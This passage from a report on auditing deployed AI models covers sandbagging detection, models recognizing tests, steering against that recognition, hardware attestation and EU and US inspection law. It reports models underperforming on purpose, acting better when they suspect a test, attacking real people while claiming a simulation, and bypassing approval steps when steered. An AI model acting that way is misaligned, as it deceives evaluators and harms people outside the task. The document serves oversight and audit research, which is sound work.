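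An audit can also flag a model wrongly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on tests than it could. One team at AISI prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three had odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives, which made them look suspicious.

A second team spent 160 person-hours examining the models' answers and activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labeling all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, still fewer than the 2.5 expected from coin flips.

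Permission to train the models was more useful for recovering hidden ability than for detecting sandbagging. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so it worked poorly as a detector. A regulator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be should therefore ask to fine-tune it before testing, even if that leaves open whether the model was holding back. Taylor and colleagues caution that full performance might be harder to restore in models that hide their ability for reasons of their own than in these, which the first team had trained to underperform unless a password was present.

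### Models that recognize tests

Even an auditor with full access has to draw conclusions about real use from tests, and leading models can often distinguish the two. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many of the properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

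Considering the possibility of a test doesn't mean acting on it. But if a model does act on it, the measured failure rate is an average over two kinds of run:

measured rate = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₂

where a is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, r₁ is its failure rate in those runs and r₂ is its failure rate in the others. Suppose, with invented failure rates, that a is 96%, r₁ is 0.1% and r₂ is 5%. The test would report a failure rate of about 0.3%. Customers, whose conversations look nothing like a test, could meet a rate close to 5%. More runs of the same test wouldn't correct the error.

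There is some evidence that telling a model its behavior is being measured can make it cheat less. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task measured their behavior. The line lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a flawed task from an ordinary benchmark. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

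Anthropic publishes its own measure of evaluation awareness. An investigating model examines the activations behind each audit transcript, and a judge scores whether awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts passed the threshold, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, so readers don't know how much to adjust the results, or in which direction.

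A model can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer who dismissed such cases would be relying on the model's judgment that it was in a test, which is sometimes wrong.

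### Steering against test recognition

Developers with access to the activations can try to suppress a model's recognition of tests and see whether its behavior gets worse. Anthropic did this with the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It first measured recognition with probes, with a tool that translates activations into words, and by asking the model afterwards how likely the conversation was to be a test. The measures agreed only weakly, but all showed high recognition in the company's automated audits. The lowest values came from scenarios built on real coding sessions.

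More realistic scenarios may help only up to a point, because some tests are inherently implausible. If an assistant finds a note from an earlier copy of itself explaining how to escape, there is good reason to suspect a test.

Anthropic built three steering vectors from texts about being tested or watched. While the model worked, the company subtracted one vector at a time at every layer, using a multiple small enough to leave the quality of the model's text nearly unchanged. It used 200 scenarios, and in most of them the model had often mentioned a test. It also tried five vectors computed from unrelated sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving, to see what steering does regardless of the vector's meaning.

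One of the three vectors, based on an AI that behaves differently when someone is watching, had a clear effect. The model mentioned tests less often and showed more misaligned behavior. For example, it more often accepted claims of authorization that it couldn't verify and bypassed steps that required approval. It still almost never helped with weapons. The other two vectors had smaller and less consistent effects.

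Some unrelated vectors changed misaligned behavior by a comparable amount, so simply disturbing the model may have caused part of the increase. The vector that contrasted testing with conversation also seems to have made the model friendlier.

In the transcripts that changed most, the model often still noted the problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. Anthropic infers that recognizing a test may do more to make the model act on a concern than to help it notice one. If so, a monitor that reads the reasoning could still catch some of these failures in real use.

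A related experiment looked at how the model recognized graders during training. Steering against this recognition reduced some presentation habits in coding tasks, such as announcing that it had followed the user's instructions. The model showed little recognition of graders in real coding sessions inside Anthropic, so habits that earn a reward in training may be less common in actual use. These habits were mostly superficial, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned tendencies.

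This check gives a rough lower bound on how much the tests overstate the model's good behavior. It can't show how the model would behave with no suspicion that it was being tested, since the steering only weakens its recognition of tests. An outside evaluator needs access to the model's activations to repeat the check, and a bank that rents the model has to rely on the developer's account.

### Attestation of the running system

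Everything so far describes a system that somebody examined, which may not be the one answering customers today. Attestation connects the two. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the host's own operating system can't read or change. For the bank's assistant it would work like this:

1. An auditor tests a complete configuration and computes a hash of each part: the weights, the system prompt, the filter and its threshold, any steering vectors, the sampling settings and the software that runs them.
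2. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software it loads into the protected area. That software hashes the other files before using them.
3. The supervisor, or a program on the customer's phone, sends the server a fresh random number.
4. The hardware signs the hashes, the random number and an encryption key for the connection. It uses a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
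5. The recipient checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate, compares the hashes with the auditor's list, and only then sends a question, encrypted so that only the protected area can read it.

The random number prevents the host from replaying an old statement. The encryption key stops the host from showing a statement from an approved server while a different server generates the answers. Customers don't need to see the prompt because they only compare its hash with the one the auditor approved.

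Apple's Private Cloud Compute has handled some AI requests from iPhones since 2024. The phones send data to a server only if the server's signed hashes appear in a public log. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs the audit itself in a protected area. The prototype ties test results for Llama 3.1 to one configuration, even when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other.

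Protected processing and file hashing add moderate overhead. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured that protected processing lowered language models' throughput by 4% to 8% on Nvidia's H100 graphics processors, and by less with larger workloads. On ordinary processors, throughput fell by under 10% and delay rose by up to 20%. A host that needed 100 graphics processors without protection would need 105 to 109 with it to handle the same traffic. Hashing the 60.8 GiB file of gpt-oss-120b at 2 gigabytes per second would take about half a minute, once, when the server starts.

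Attestation would have exposed the unapproved edit to Grok's prompt, since the hash would have stopped matching at about 3:15 that morning. A supervisor who tests the bank's assistant every week can also use attestation to check whether the results can still be combined.

The hashes have to cover everything that affects the model's output. If the signed software fetches its prompt from an ordinary database without hashing it, an employee can rewrite the prompt and the statement stays valid. Retrieved documents have to be hashed too, and a filter on another machine needs its own statement. Attackers can also compromise the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that extracted signing keys from such processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the host has.

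Attestation proves that the approved configuration ran, but not that it behaves well. If the auditor missed a hidden objective in the weights, the hash will still match and every signature will be valid. This matters less for runtime controls, because the auditor can read the prompt and measure the filter. An attested hash gives assurance about trained-in behavior only to the extent that the auditor's tests do.

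### What the law lets authorities see

The EU's AI Act gives the strongest powers of inspection. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand a model provider's documentation. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, though the wording seems broad enough to include them. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

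Article 92 concerns models, so it doesn't cover prompts and filters that another company adds. Under Article 75, the AI Office can also supervise an AI system if the same company provides both the system and its model, which would include the filters on ChatGPT or Fable. The bank's assistant runs on another company's model, so national authorities supervise it. For high-risk systems that banks use to provide financial services, Article 74 normally makes the financial supervisor the responsible authority. The supervisor can see the documentation and, under strict conditions, the source code. An assistant that only answers questions about savings probably isn't high-risk.

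The Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more detailed. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter report to the AI Office on their most capable models, including how each model should rank instructions and what its system prompt is. They also give independent evaluators access to each model's version with the fewest safeguards. The code is voluntary, but it covers both trained-in behavior and runtime controls.

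American state laws rely mostly on documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must explain how the developer assesses its safeguards and uses outside evaluators. For each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. The law covers both runtime and training safeguards but gives the state no right to inspect weights, prompts or filters. The state enforces it with penalties of up to $1 million for violations such as false statements about risk. Developers must also report certain incidents, including some in which a model, outside of testing, deceives its developer to get around controls.

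New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires safety frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The audits could examine both weights and runtime controls, but an auditor who receives only documents would be in the same position as METR with Anthropic's risk report.

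Federal purchasing rules concentrate on runtime controls. A July 2025 executive order on political neutrality in AI lets vendors show compliance by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and directs officials to avoid demanding weights where practicable. The Office of Management and Budget's December guidance, memorandum M-26-04, requires agencies to obtain at least basic documents, such as a model card and an acceptable use policy, and lets them request more, including information about system prompts and content filters. An agency can therefore learn from disclosures about an instruction that slants the answers, but it has to test the model to find a slant that comes from training.

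| Rule | Weights and trained-in behavior | Runtime controls | Main form of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Yes | Only as far as they belong to the model's evaluation | Documents, API, other technical means |
| EU AI Act, Article 75 | Yes | Yes, if one company provides both model and system | Supervision by the AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | Reports, access for evaluators |
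| California SB 53 | On paper | On paper | Published documents, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | On paper | On paper | Published documents, incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Possibly | Possibly | Independent audit from 2028 |
| US federal purchasing | Test results, not the weights themselves | Yes | Documents from the vendor |

None of these rules requires attestation, and most of the rights they grant go to authorities rather than customers. The EU's AI Act entitles a company that builds on a general-purpose model to information about the model's abilities and limits, but a bank that wants to see the host's prompt or test its filter has to negotiate for that access.

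### Evidence a deployer can request

A small bank probably won't get a copy of a leading developer's filter, but it can reasonably expect written notice of changes, a complete record of its own traffic and a statement of whether the host uses undisclosed controls. The best time to ask for these is before signing the contract.

| Control | Evidence to request | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in behavior | Failure rates on named tests, with the number of trials; outside auditors' findings and level of access; results with test recognition suppressed | Whether the tests resemble the bank's use, and whether they used the same version |
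| Fine-tuning and quantization | Hash and precision of the weights in use; description of any added training data; safety results from after the change | Whether the tested file is the one being served |
| System prompt | The full text sent to the model, including filled-in variables and the host's additions; dated changes | Whether answers change as expected when a rule is removed |
| Filter | Written policy, threshold and action; detection and false-positive rates on the same texts before and after each update; a copy for testing, if available | Whether fewer false positives came with more missed requests |
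| Fallback | Name of the replacement model; the notice or code that records a switch | Whether the bank can count the switches and find the affected answers |
| Steering and token scores | A signed statement of whether the host uses any; vectors, layers and strengths for those it does | Whether the other abilities the bank needs hold up with steering on |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, penalties and any watermark | Whether the safety tests used the same settings |
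| Logs | Retention period, who can read them, and a nightly hash sent to an outside party | Whether a chosen answer can be traced to its full configuration |
| The running system | An attestation statement with a fresh random number, and the auditor's list of approved hashes | Which parts the hashes leave out |
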